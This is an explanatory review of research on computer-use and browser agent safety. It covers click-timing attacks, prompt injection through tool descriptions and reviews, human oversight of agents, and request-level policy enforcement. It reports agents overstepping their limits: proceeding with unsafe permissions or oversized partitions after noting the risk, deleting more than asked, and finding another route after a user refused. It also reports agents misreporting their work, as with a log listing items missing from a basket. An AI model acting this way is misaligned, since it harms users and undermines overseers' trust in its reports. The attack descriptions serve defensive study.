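Agents listed in the same row had the same results. The three that withstood layout changes click by naming a page element. If the element has moved, the click still lands on it, and if it is gone, the click usually fails harmlessly. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks by coordinates and failed every case, so how an agent clicks seems to matter more here than how it observes the page.

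Automation tools can add their own protection. Before clicking, Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, checks that the element has stayed in place for at least two animation frames and that nothing else would receive the click. It doesn't check whether details on the page, such as the kettle's $39 price, have changed.

The agents had no defence against data changes or expiry in these tests, but the results don't show how often such errors happen in normal browsing, because the researchers timed the synthetic changes to fall while the model was reasoning. They also judged some of the live cases harshly. An agent counted as vulnerable if it reported a share price a few seconds out of date, although a person reading the price aloud could make the same mistake.

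### The gap on desktops and phones

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reported the time between screenshot and click in ten OSWorld tasks using Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. On Android phones, *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. In November 2026, *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) still reported a response time of 5.3 seconds for an agent running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model.

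Xu then tested three classes of attack between the screenshot and the click. A new window captured 30 of 45 clicks when it covered the whole screen, but none when it was smaller. A window that was hidden during the screenshot and then appeared over the target captured all 45. Changing a web page without altering its appearance also succeeded in all 45 trials.

Other models did no better overall. Hidden windows captured 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, but only because those models aimed at slightly different points. Attacks that invisibly changed the page succeeded at least 91% of the time against both models.

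### Looking again before the click

Both papers propose pre-execution validation, in which a mediation layer checks for changes immediately before it lets an action through, but they look for those changes in different places.

Jiang and colleagues monitor the page itself while the model reasons. When the agent takes its observation, their software attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, altered text or a disabled button, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the click, the software checks both records. If either contains a change, it cancels the click and alerts the user; otherwise, the click goes ahead.

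The researchers added the monitors to OpenAI's sample app and ran each of the 14 DynWeb cases ten times. Every case produced the error at least once without the monitors, and none did with them. The monitors added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the model in its system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

However, every DynWeb case contains a change, and this test measures only whether the wrong action occurred, so a program that never clicked would also have scored perfectly. Jiang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and they concede that refreshing adverts and widgets can cause unnecessary pauses. A visible countdown would be worse, because it changes the page's text every second and the monitor would cancel every attempt to submit the code beside it.

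Just before a click, Xu's defence takes a second screenshot and compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same square in the screenshot given to the model. It then compares the rest of the screen, and finally checks the list of open windows for new ones whose titles resemble warnings. A large enough difference at any stage cancels the click. The defence adds less than 0.1 seconds per action.

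The check stopped the click in all 180 trials with overlays and hidden windows, but half of those trials used small overlays that had captured no clicks even without a defence. Xu also reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. If each trial was a single check, the upper limit used earlier for zero results allows a true false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, 95% of 30-step tasks would be needlessly interrupted at least once.

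The defence would probably raise false alarms on busy screens, because it cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target square have changed. On the 1920 by 1080 screen in the experiments, that is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. An animated advert would easily change more pixels than that.

Su and colleagues reimplemented Xu's check and ran it on 49 tasks with changing web pages and no attacker. Success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with a large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with a smaller one. They blame harmless refreshes, which a pixel comparison can't distinguish from changes that matter. Results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On mostly static desktop tasks, the check did no harm. Their alternative uses a small model to judge whether a change affects the pending action, and it raised success with the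 large model to 44.2%. They have an interest in their own system doing better, and they didn't test it against attackers.

Xu's check stopped one of 45 attacks that changed a page without changing its appearance, and only because an unrelated browser animation triggered it. Adjusting the thresholds can't fix this, because if the button looks the same but now sends the order somewhere else, the two screenshots are identical. A monitor inside the page might record the change, but it can't detect a window that the operating system draws over the browser, so a desktop agent needs both kinds of check. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's structure but did not build one.

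After detecting a change, the agent can ask the model again, but this takes several more seconds, during which the screen may change again. Chen and Wang tested this with a slowly moving balloon that the agent had to click. At two pixels per second, the original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials, while asking the model again failed in every trial. Updating only the coordinates, without asking the model again, succeeded every time. When the screen changed once and then stayed still, asking again worked in 98 or 99 trials out of 100.

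In the kettle example, this suggests that the program can find the Buy button again and click it if the button has moved, but the model has to reconsider the purchase if the price has risen to $54.

### Who could exploit the gap?

Xu assumes an attacker who can already run code in the user's desktop session. On an ordinary computer, such code can often read the user's files and send its own clicks, so the attacker gains little by redirecting the agent's. This weakens the study's practical claim. The attack would matter more where the hostile code has fewer permissions than the agent, as a restricted browser extension might.

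The problem is clearer on phones, because Android isolates apps from each other and makes them request permission for sensitive functions. Qian and colleagues assume only that the user has installed a hostile app with none of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, and has asked the agent to do something in it. The hostile app brought another app to the front between the agent's look and its tap, which redirected single actions by all six agents tested, in every trial. It could then do things it had no permission to do, such as send text messages. Even without an attack, if a call comes in while the agent is reasoning, its tap on "send" may answer the phone.

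The attacker in the browser study needs to control only a web page that the agent visits, which is a far weaker requirement. But a page's owner already decides what its buttons do, so a dishonest shop can attach a subscription to its Buy button without relying on timing. Timing helps more when the attacker controls only part of the page, such as an advert. It also helps against a mediation layer that inspects the page, because the page can be harmless when the layer approves it and change afterwards.

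More careful checking can increase the risk by delaying the click. Qian and colleagues found that forcing an agent to reason for longer, as a safety measure, gives an attacker more time to change the screen. A second model that reviews each action, or a user who takes a minute to answer a prompt, has the same effect. An approval can also be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Any slow check therefore needs to be followed by a quick check that the screen hasn't changed.

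### Why a short gap remains

Even the quick check leaves a gap, because browsers report page changes with a slight delay and the final check and the click are separate commands. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of reasoning beforehand.

An attacker would have to guess when this short gap will occur. Suppose the reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds. A single change at the best moment then falls within the gap with probability w/(b − a). For reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the researchers succeeded twice with a fixed time and three times with random ones. The risk to one user is low, but an attacker could use a popular page to try this on thousands of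 agents.

Removing the gap requires making the check and the action a single operation. Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways browsers could do this. The browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target while the click goes through. Or the agent could submit the click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would perform the click only if the condition still held.

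Either would settle whether the click reaches the right button, but neither would control the price, which is stored on the shop's server. The shop could raise it after the browser has confirmed that the page still shows $39. A fully atomic purchase would need an instruction such as "place this order only if the total is at most $50", and the shop would have to check the total in the same step that records the order. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar point about company servers. Suppose a service needs two of its three machines, and two agents each have permission to switch off a different one. Each permission was reasonable when it was given, but the service fails if both agents act, and only a check at the moment of the change can prevent that.

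Databases already offer such operations, and Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much they help in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They simulated sixteen kinds of infrastructure change, such as restarting a job or granting a role, while another program altered the same records. A check followed by a separate write allowed unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same as no check at all, because the researchers timed the alteration to fall between the check and the write. Checks built into the write allowed none of the unsafe changes they were designed to prevent.

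The choice of condition mattered too. A check that the record's version number was unchanged blocked 80% of writes after harmless changes. A check of the facts the action depended on blocked none of those writes, but it missed all five hazards that its designers had not listed. Similarly, an order checked only against its total would go through if a new review appeared, but also if the shop had switched the kettle to a different model at the same price.

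Partial measures have achieved less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 66 tasks for agents that call tools by name. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging tools reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw from 12% to 8%. Few shops offer conditional orders today, so for most purchases the remaining option is to check the outgoing request. This check happens closer to the shop's decision than the click does, but still before it.

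## What can an agent do wrong with no attacker, and when should it ask the user?

An agent can do damage even if nobody has tampered with the page and nothing on it moves. Asked to buy a kettle, it might press "Buy now" instead of "Add to basket", accept a warranty the user didn't want, or guess which of two saved addresses to use. A filter for hostile text won't catch any of these errors. The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask the user before an important step, but that works only if the agent recognises that the step is important and the user pays attention to the question.

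The simplest error is a wrong click, which even recent models still make. The agent may notice the mistake in the next screenshot and try again, but that doesn't help if the click has placed an order. Agents can also drift off task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that uses more than 67,000 human annotations to score the process as well as the outcome, found that Claude Opus 5 Max once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. On a test machine this only wastes time, but in a logged-in browser any of those actions could change something in the user's accounts.

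### Pressing on regardless

An agent can err by acting at all. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is possible, safe or appropriate "blind goal-directedness". The researchers built BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks based on OSWorld, and ran nine models on it for up to 15 steps per task. A language model judged whether each agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had carried it out. The judge agreed with human labels about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

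| Pattern (30 tasks each) | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Posting the contents of a text file as a comment, although the file contains a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing | Running one of two scripts without reading either, and so deleting the user's files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Creating a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |

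The last row has the lowest completion rate because nearly half of its tasks are impossible, but a failed attempt can still do harm. When agents couldn't create the partition through the graphical interface, some used shell commands instead, which sometimes damaged the disk's partition table so badly that the machine wouldn't start.

A low completion rate can also reflect a lack of skill. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, attempted the undesirable action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 attempted it less often, in 63.3% of tasks, but completed it more often, in 38.9%.

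In some runs the model identified the problem and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini noted that the requested file permissions would let anyone on the machine read and change the user's files, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the unsafe one. Claude Sonnet 4 described the giant partition as unsafe and unrealistic but continued because the user had asked for it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning could have stopped both actions.

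Both of these runs used prompts that told the agent to consider safety and context. Such prompts did help on average. When the prompt also told the agent to pause and reflect before each step, the share of tasks with blind goal-directedness fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Similar instructions had almost no effect against injections or changing pages. They may work better here because the warning signs are often visible and nobody is trying to persuade the model to ignore them.

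Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until the behaviour appeared reliably, so the 80.8% average across all tasks doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents may do much better, since bad outcomes on OpenAI's own safety benchmark fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. Shayegani and colleagues say the misbehaviour part tests for occasional mistakes caused by limited ability or flawed reasoning. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but blind goal-directedness could become more harmful as models improve, because a capable agent completes more of what it sets out to do.

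### Finishing the task and damaging something else

Many of the requests in *Just Do It!?* were flawed. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) instead tested clear, harmless requests that an agent could complete safely. They took 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already do, kept the instructions, and changed the surroundings to produce 45 new tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser history now also includes other sites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take the shortcut of deleting everything.

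Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the stated goal in all 45 tasks, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it also broke a safety condition. It would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether the YouTube entries were gone. It did worst on tasks where the hazard was overwriting or deleting something. The unsafe route was often easier by design, so we should also expect a lower rate in everyday use.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that reviewed each action before it took effect. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. With so few tasks, the improvement could be due to chance.

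The same guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had judged 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary OSWorld runs but scored only 50% on those from the modified tasks, where always answering "allowed" would have scored 53%. The guardrail seems to have missed the same hazards as the agent, probably because a click that deletes too much can look like progress.

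Finding such cases by hand is slow. The 300 tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which also start from harmless-looking instructions, took more than 1,000 hours of expert work. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) automates the search by slightly rewording OSWorld tasks, running them and refining the ones most likely to cause harm. This makes it easier to test new models, but a search for failures can't measure how common they are.

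Shops create another hazard with dark patterns, which are page designs meant to sell people things they didn't ask for. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 types, including pre-ticked boxes and trick questions. An agent based on GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it treated this as a required step in subscribing to a content creator. When a site added an item the user hadn't requested to the basket, some agents noticed it in their reasoning but didn't remove it, because removing it wasn't part of the task. An agent buying a kettle could likewise pay for a warranty that the site had added.

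### Which steps should make an agent pause?

A critical point is a step at which the agent should pause and consult the user before acting. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe a family of small browser agents from Microsoft that learn to recognise such points. They classify each task by three questions:

- If the task needs an irreversible action, has the user authorised it?
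- Has the user given all the details of the task?
- Has the user supplied the personal information that the site requires?

Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight types of critical point. Four of them might look like this for a kettle:

| Request | What is missing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy me a kettle." | Permission to order, the choice of kettle, the address | Ask for the details, fill them in, then ask before ordering |
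| "Buy this kettle and send it to [name and address]." | Permission to order | Fill in every page, then ask before ordering |
| "Buy me a kettle. You may place the order." | The choice of kettle, the address | Ask for the details, then order |
| "Buy this kettle for [name and address]. You may place the order." | Nothing | Order without pausing |

Under this scheme, the word "buy" doesn't count as permission, so an agent told to buy a kettle under $50 should ask the user before placing the order.

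GPT-5.4 produces training examples by attempting many tasks with a simulated user who answers its questions. A language model classifies each task from the request and the screenshots, and a separate check tests whether the agent behaved as that classification requires. Awadallah and colleagues discard any run that crosses a critical point without approval, and the Fara-1.5 models learn by imitating the rest. Their predecessor, Fara-7B, learned to always stop at irreversible steps, whereas the new models learn to complete them once the user agrees. They learn this partly by practising on six imitation services, including an email site and a marketplace, where messages and orders have no real effect.

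Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B. This shows that the training didn't make them worse at stopping, but it doesn't show how many critical points they miss. The scheme also depends mainly on what the user has supplied, so it doesn't obviously cover a surprise at checkout, such as a delivery charge that takes the total to $54.

Benchmarks can discourage agents from pausing. The team's earlier test penalised agents that stopped at a customer-details page, even when the only way to continue was to invent the user's personal information. The revised test counts stopping there as a success.

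Google's Chrome browser combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists three triggers for a confirmation:

- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome checks the address against a fixed list before the agent opens certain sites, such as those for banking or medical records.
- **Password-manager sign-in.** Chrome asks before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. This appears to be a fixed rule too, since the browser controls the sign-in and the model has no direct access to stored passwords.
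- **Purchases, messages and other consequential actions.** Here the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or hand the step to the user. This relies on a model's judgement.

For the kettle, neither fixed rule is likely to apply, because an ordinary shop isn't a bank and the user has already signed in. Whether Chrome asks before the order therefore depends on a model recognising the Buy button as consequential. (Chrome also has a separate model that vets each action and limits which sites the agent can use.)

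Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, shows why a fixed rule for purchases is hard to write. It labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). It always asks the user before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model decides each time whether to ask. Because of the semantic gap, the fixed labels can't separate "Place order" from "Show more reviews", which are both button clicks.

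### Plans, live views and taking over

A user can also step in before or during a run. In Magentic-UI, the agent first writes a plan as a list of ordinary sentences and starts only when the user accepts it. The user can edit any step, for example to name a shop they trust. Agreeing on a plan takes less work than correcting a finished task, but the agent writes the plan before it has worked through the shop's pages, so it can't include a charge that appears at the checkout.

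Magentic-UI lets the user watch the browser during the run, pause the agent, take over the mouse and hand control back. The user can also list the sites the agent may visit, and Magentic-UI asks for approval before the agent goes anywhere else. Chrome provides a log of the agent's steps and lets the user pause the agent or take over.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends step confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It argues that developers should explicitly choose a form of oversight for each kind of risky action, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions. For a payment, it may be best for the user to take over. In Parker's example of a T-shirt purchase, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the order. The user then sees the shop's own total rather than the agent's description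 of it.

### Do people notice an agent's errors?

All of these controls assume that the user can tell when something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in three studies of Magentic-UI's agent, each with 12 people. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes Magentic-UI, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

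In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. Only one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a basket went wrong. That participant had also asked for two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items, but the basket held only two items.

A harder task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

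In the second study, people judged finished runs with the help of three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

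For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence in a study of 36 people using a coding agent. Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

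Tang and colleagues compared how often people avoided dark patterns, which are manipulative website designs, when working alone and when supervising an agent. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others, with the option to pause or reject its actions. They avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising, four equally often and two less often. The study's text counts 14 improvements, apparently including the ties. People avoided bad defaults 33% of the time alone and 80% when supervising, while the figures for forced registration were 40% and 25%. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

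The gain is measured against people working alone, so some of it may come from Operator rather than from the person watching. Participants also avoided some traps simply by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected.

Supervising the agent narrowed what people looked at, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. Several participants examined only the product the agent had chosen. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the page and realised they might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

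### How approval becomes a habit

Errors in a long log are hard to notice, but a prompt that names a single action should be easier to judge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such prompts on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 that the tasks required and 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant used named tools rather than a screen, so the prompts could describe each action in plain language.

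The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40.3%. Thirty of those approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. They might have been stricter with their own money.

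Another 44 people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved the other eight actions. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46.1% of the time. Cutting the number of prompts therefore didn't make people more selective. But sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, which is probably too short for habits to form.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use agents at work described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. They also found that agents did more than they had asked without breaking any permission rule. According to the study, agents look for another route after a user refuses a request. A refusal therefore has to block the effect, such as the purchase, not just one click that leads to it.

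Some users stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports come from people who had trouble, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

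### When is it worth asking?

The case for asking the user to confirm is strongest just before the agent places the order. The user knows whether they want a warranty, while a reviewing model can only estimate it. Most of the steps in buying a kettle are easy to reverse, so one question before the order is only a small interruption. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Many also wanted to make financial decisions themselves.

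A confirmation stops an unwanted action only if the agent asks and the user refuses. The guardrail in *OSGuard* caught roughly 70% of unsafe actions, and Yan's participants refused about 60% of unrequested ones when they had to decide on every action. A system with both rates would stop about 42% (0.7 × 0.6). This estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and the actions a model flags may be the ones people find easiest to refuse. Still, if the agent asked about every unwanted action and users refused at the same rate, the result would rise only to about 60%.

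The wording of the prompt also matters. An agent's own account of its work can be wrong, as in the pizza log, and a prompt based on that account would repeat the error. A hijacked agent could also describe a harmful action as routine. A separate program could avoid both problems by taking the items, total and address from the basket page or the outgoing request. The prompt would then read "1 kettle, $39, plus $15 delivery" instead of "complete the purchase". As after any slow check, the program should compare these details again before it releases the order.

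Getting approval is harder when the user is away. Eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent working and come back later. If the agent stops at the checkout, the kettle isn't bought until they return, but if it continues, it places an order nobody has approved. Users can instead decide in advance, for instance by setting a $50 spending limit that a program outside the model enforces.

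Yan's experiment suggests that people are reluctant to do this. A third group of 35 people set standing rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions, or 67%, more than either of the other groups. The rules covered whole categories, so "never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride the user had requested. A spending limit for a single task may be easier to accept, because it would allow the kettle but still rule out a $54 total.

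## Where in a browser can an action be checked before it takes effect?

A mediation layer can enforce a spending limit only if it recognises a purchase when the agent makes one. When an agent presses "Place order" in a browser, the action begins as a click at a point on the screen. The browser assigns the click to an element of the page, the page's code turns it into an HTTP request, and the browser sends the request to a particular origin. The mediation layer can check the action at any of these stages, but it has different information at each.

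### From the click to the shop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a task in which an agent may check out on Amazon only if the total is less than $50. A rule about clicks can't express this condition because of the semantic gap, meaning that the same point on the screen may hold a Buy button on one page and an advert on the next.

Rules about an agent's other basic commands have the same weakness, because nobody can list every sequence of actions that leads to a given page. Meng and colleagues blocked the command that opens an address to keep an agent away from the discussion site Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

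| Form of the action | What a check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A position on the screen | Which button is there |
| Page element | The label "Place order" and the button's place in the page | What the shop's code does after the press |
| HTTP request | The address and data that the browser sends | Anything the request leaves out, which may include the price |
| Origin | Which site receives the request | Whether the agent is buying a kettle or changing the account password |

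A check on the request comes closest to the purchase itself, because the shop acts on the request regardless of how the button looked. A check on the origin is simpler and can keep the agent out of the user's email, but it applies the same rule to everything on the shop's site.

### Checking the request

CELLMATE intercepts HTTP requests with a browser extension. Whatever clicks or keystrokes the agent uses to place an order, the browser must send the shop a request, and the extension can block that request.

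The extension still needs a description of what each request does, because few addresses are as clear as one ending in "place-order". CELLMATE relies on an agent sitemap, a file in which a site's developers list and name its security-relevant requests. In the researchers' partial sitemap for Amazon, fetching the cart page is called ViewCart, submitting a change to the cart is UpdateCart, and submitting the final checkout form is PlaceOrder. An entry can also specify where to find a value that a rule needs, such as the order total.

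The developers, or a third party such as an employer's administrator, then write policies using these names. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. For the kettle, the process would run like this:

1. The user asks for a kettle under $50 and names the shop.
2. A language model predicts which sites the task needs. For each site, it picks the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in any values, here a maximum of $50.
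3. The user reviews the policies in a dialog and can change them. Once approved, they stay fixed unless the user updates them.
4. The agent shops. On the checkout page, a script from the extension reads the total and keeps its record up to date.
5. The agent presses the button, and the extension recognises the outgoing request as PlaceOrder. It releases the request if the total is $39 and blocks it if delivery has raised the total to $54.

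The model in the second step reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the policies, so a hostile review can't influence its choice. After that, ordinary code makes every decision about what the agent may do, and the limit holds even if an injection has completely taken over the agent. The user has to name the shop, though. CELLMATE grants no permissions for a request as vague as "buy a kettle", because the model would have to guess which accounts the agent may use.

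A limit on each order doesn't limit total spending, since an agent could place two orders of $49. CELLMATE can therefore count matching requests and allow only one.

The price check is weaker than the rest of the design. Amazon's total appears only on the checkout page, which is gone by the time the browser sends the order request, so the extension has to use the last total it recorded. CELLMATE therefore relies on the interface for the amount, although Meng and colleagues write that it never relies on the interface to interpret actions. If an agent changed the quantity and ordered immediately, the extension might approve the order based on an old total. The researchers reduce this risk by slowing down rapid commands so that the page has time to update. Amazon also disables its checkout button while it recalculates the total.

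### What the CELLMATE tests measured

Meng and colleagues tested how accurately models choose policies on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set in more than 94% of the tasks in every category.

For a spending limit, the model also has to fill in the right values. Of the 32 retail tasks that needed values such as a price or a quantity, Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the policies and the values right in 81%, GPT-5.1 in 84% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 97%. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

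The errors differ in their consequences. One model let the agent create a list but didn't let it rename the list as the user had asked. That error would only have stopped the task. Another model treated a wishlist as a shopping cart and gave the agent permission to add items to the cart. The user could catch such a mistake in the dialog, but people often approve permissions that a task doesn't need.

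The researchers tested enforcement with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. In their runs, WASP's own injections succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models, too rarely to test a defence thoroughly. The researchers therefore assumed an attacker who already controlled the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that carried out the benchmark's attacker goals on the code-hosting site GitLab, such as deleting projects and giving the attacker access to a repository. The active policies allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

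Every script attempted something the policies forbade, so the result confirms that the extension enforces its rules but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. The statistical limits used earlier for zero results don't apply, because the scripts were not a sample of the attacks an agent might meet.

CELLMATE made 11 page navigations take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on whether the sitemap had 100 or 300 entries. This added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per navigation, which is small compared with the several seconds a model takes to choose each action.

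### What a request check leaves open

CELLMATE depends on sites to publish accurate sitemaps. Meng and colleagues compiled one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions, and compare the work to writing documentation for programmers. If a sitemap omits or misdescribes an action, only the browser's existing protections apply. The researchers argue that developers want to protect their users, as they already do with other security settings. That seems plausible for GitLab, but less so for a shop that adds warranties to the basket, since it profits from purchases that a strict policy would block.

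*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, which sets out what agents may do there. The standard leaves enforcement to each site, partly because small sites couldn't afford a strong mechanism. The file gives a site clear rules to enforce against badly behaved agents, but it doesn't by itself protect a user whose agent has been hijacked.

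WebMCP lets a site offer agents named tools, so that an agent could call a booking tool instead of clicking through a calendar. Google (2026) has opened a public trial in Chrome, starting with version 149. Named calls narrow the semantic gap between an agent's input and its effect, but the site writes the tools' descriptions and the model has to read them. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* describes how a malicious site can put instructions in a tool's description, and how an honest site's tool can return a review that contains malicious instructions.

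CELLMATE also doesn't track data flow. If the agent reads an attacker's text and then sends a request the policy allows, the extension doesn't check whether the text caused the request. If a policy lets the agent comment on GitLab issues, it doesn't limit what the comments contain.

Some actions bypass the extension's check. Many sites use WebSockets, connections that stay open for live updates, and often send messages over them in private formats that a general tool can't interpret. Meng and colleagues also assume that the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools. The extension couldn't check an agent that started a second browser, as Claude Code did on Willison's machine. Only a monitor on the computer itself could track what the agent did there.

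The extension must also be safe from other extensions. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports a flaw that let an extension with only basic permissions take over Chrome's Gemini panel. The attack misused a browser function that ad blockers legitimately use to alter web requests. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026. A check built into the browser would not depend on other extensions, but only the browser's maker can build one in for ordinary users. A filter on the network would be harder to bypass, but it is usually too coarse to tell one action from another.

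### Judging a button by its place in the page

Without a sitemap, a defence has to infer from the page what each button does. The page mixes the developer's structure with text from reviewers and advertisers, so a model that reads all of it to set permissions could itself be compromised by a prompt injection. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk by giving the model very little of the page at a time.

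Each element in the DOM sits directly inside one other, so exactly one path leads from the top of the page to any button. Prismata uses a language model to judge whether the user's task needs a button, and gives the model only the task and the path to that button. Suppose an agent is buying a kettle, and a review on the product page contains an instruction to change the account password. The review isn't on the path to the account settings button, so it isn't in the model's input. The model judges that buying a kettle doesn't require account settings, and Prismata disables the button.

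Some buttons, such as "Reply" under a review, sit inside untrusted content. Prismata therefore also works down each path one level at a time, labelling each level before revealing the next. A heading such as "Reviews", or a name such as "review-card" in the page's code, indicates that other people's text follows. Prismata assigns lower trust to everything below that point, and no element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. Villa and colleagues adapted this principle from an integrity model that K. J. Biba published in 1977.

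Each element e receives the stricter of the two resulting permissions:

cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_Biba(e))

Here, judging the whole path at once gives cap_gate, and reading it level by level gives cap_Biba. An attacker's text can influence both only if it lies on the path to the button with no warning sign above it.

In Prismata, a separate model that reads only the task decides which kinds of content the agent needs. If the task is to cancel a subscription, Prismata removes reviews and adverts. When the user wants the best-reviewed kettle, the agent can read the reviews but can't use any buttons inside them. Ordinary code applies these decisions before the agent receives the page. It also rejects any command aimed at an element the agent may not use.

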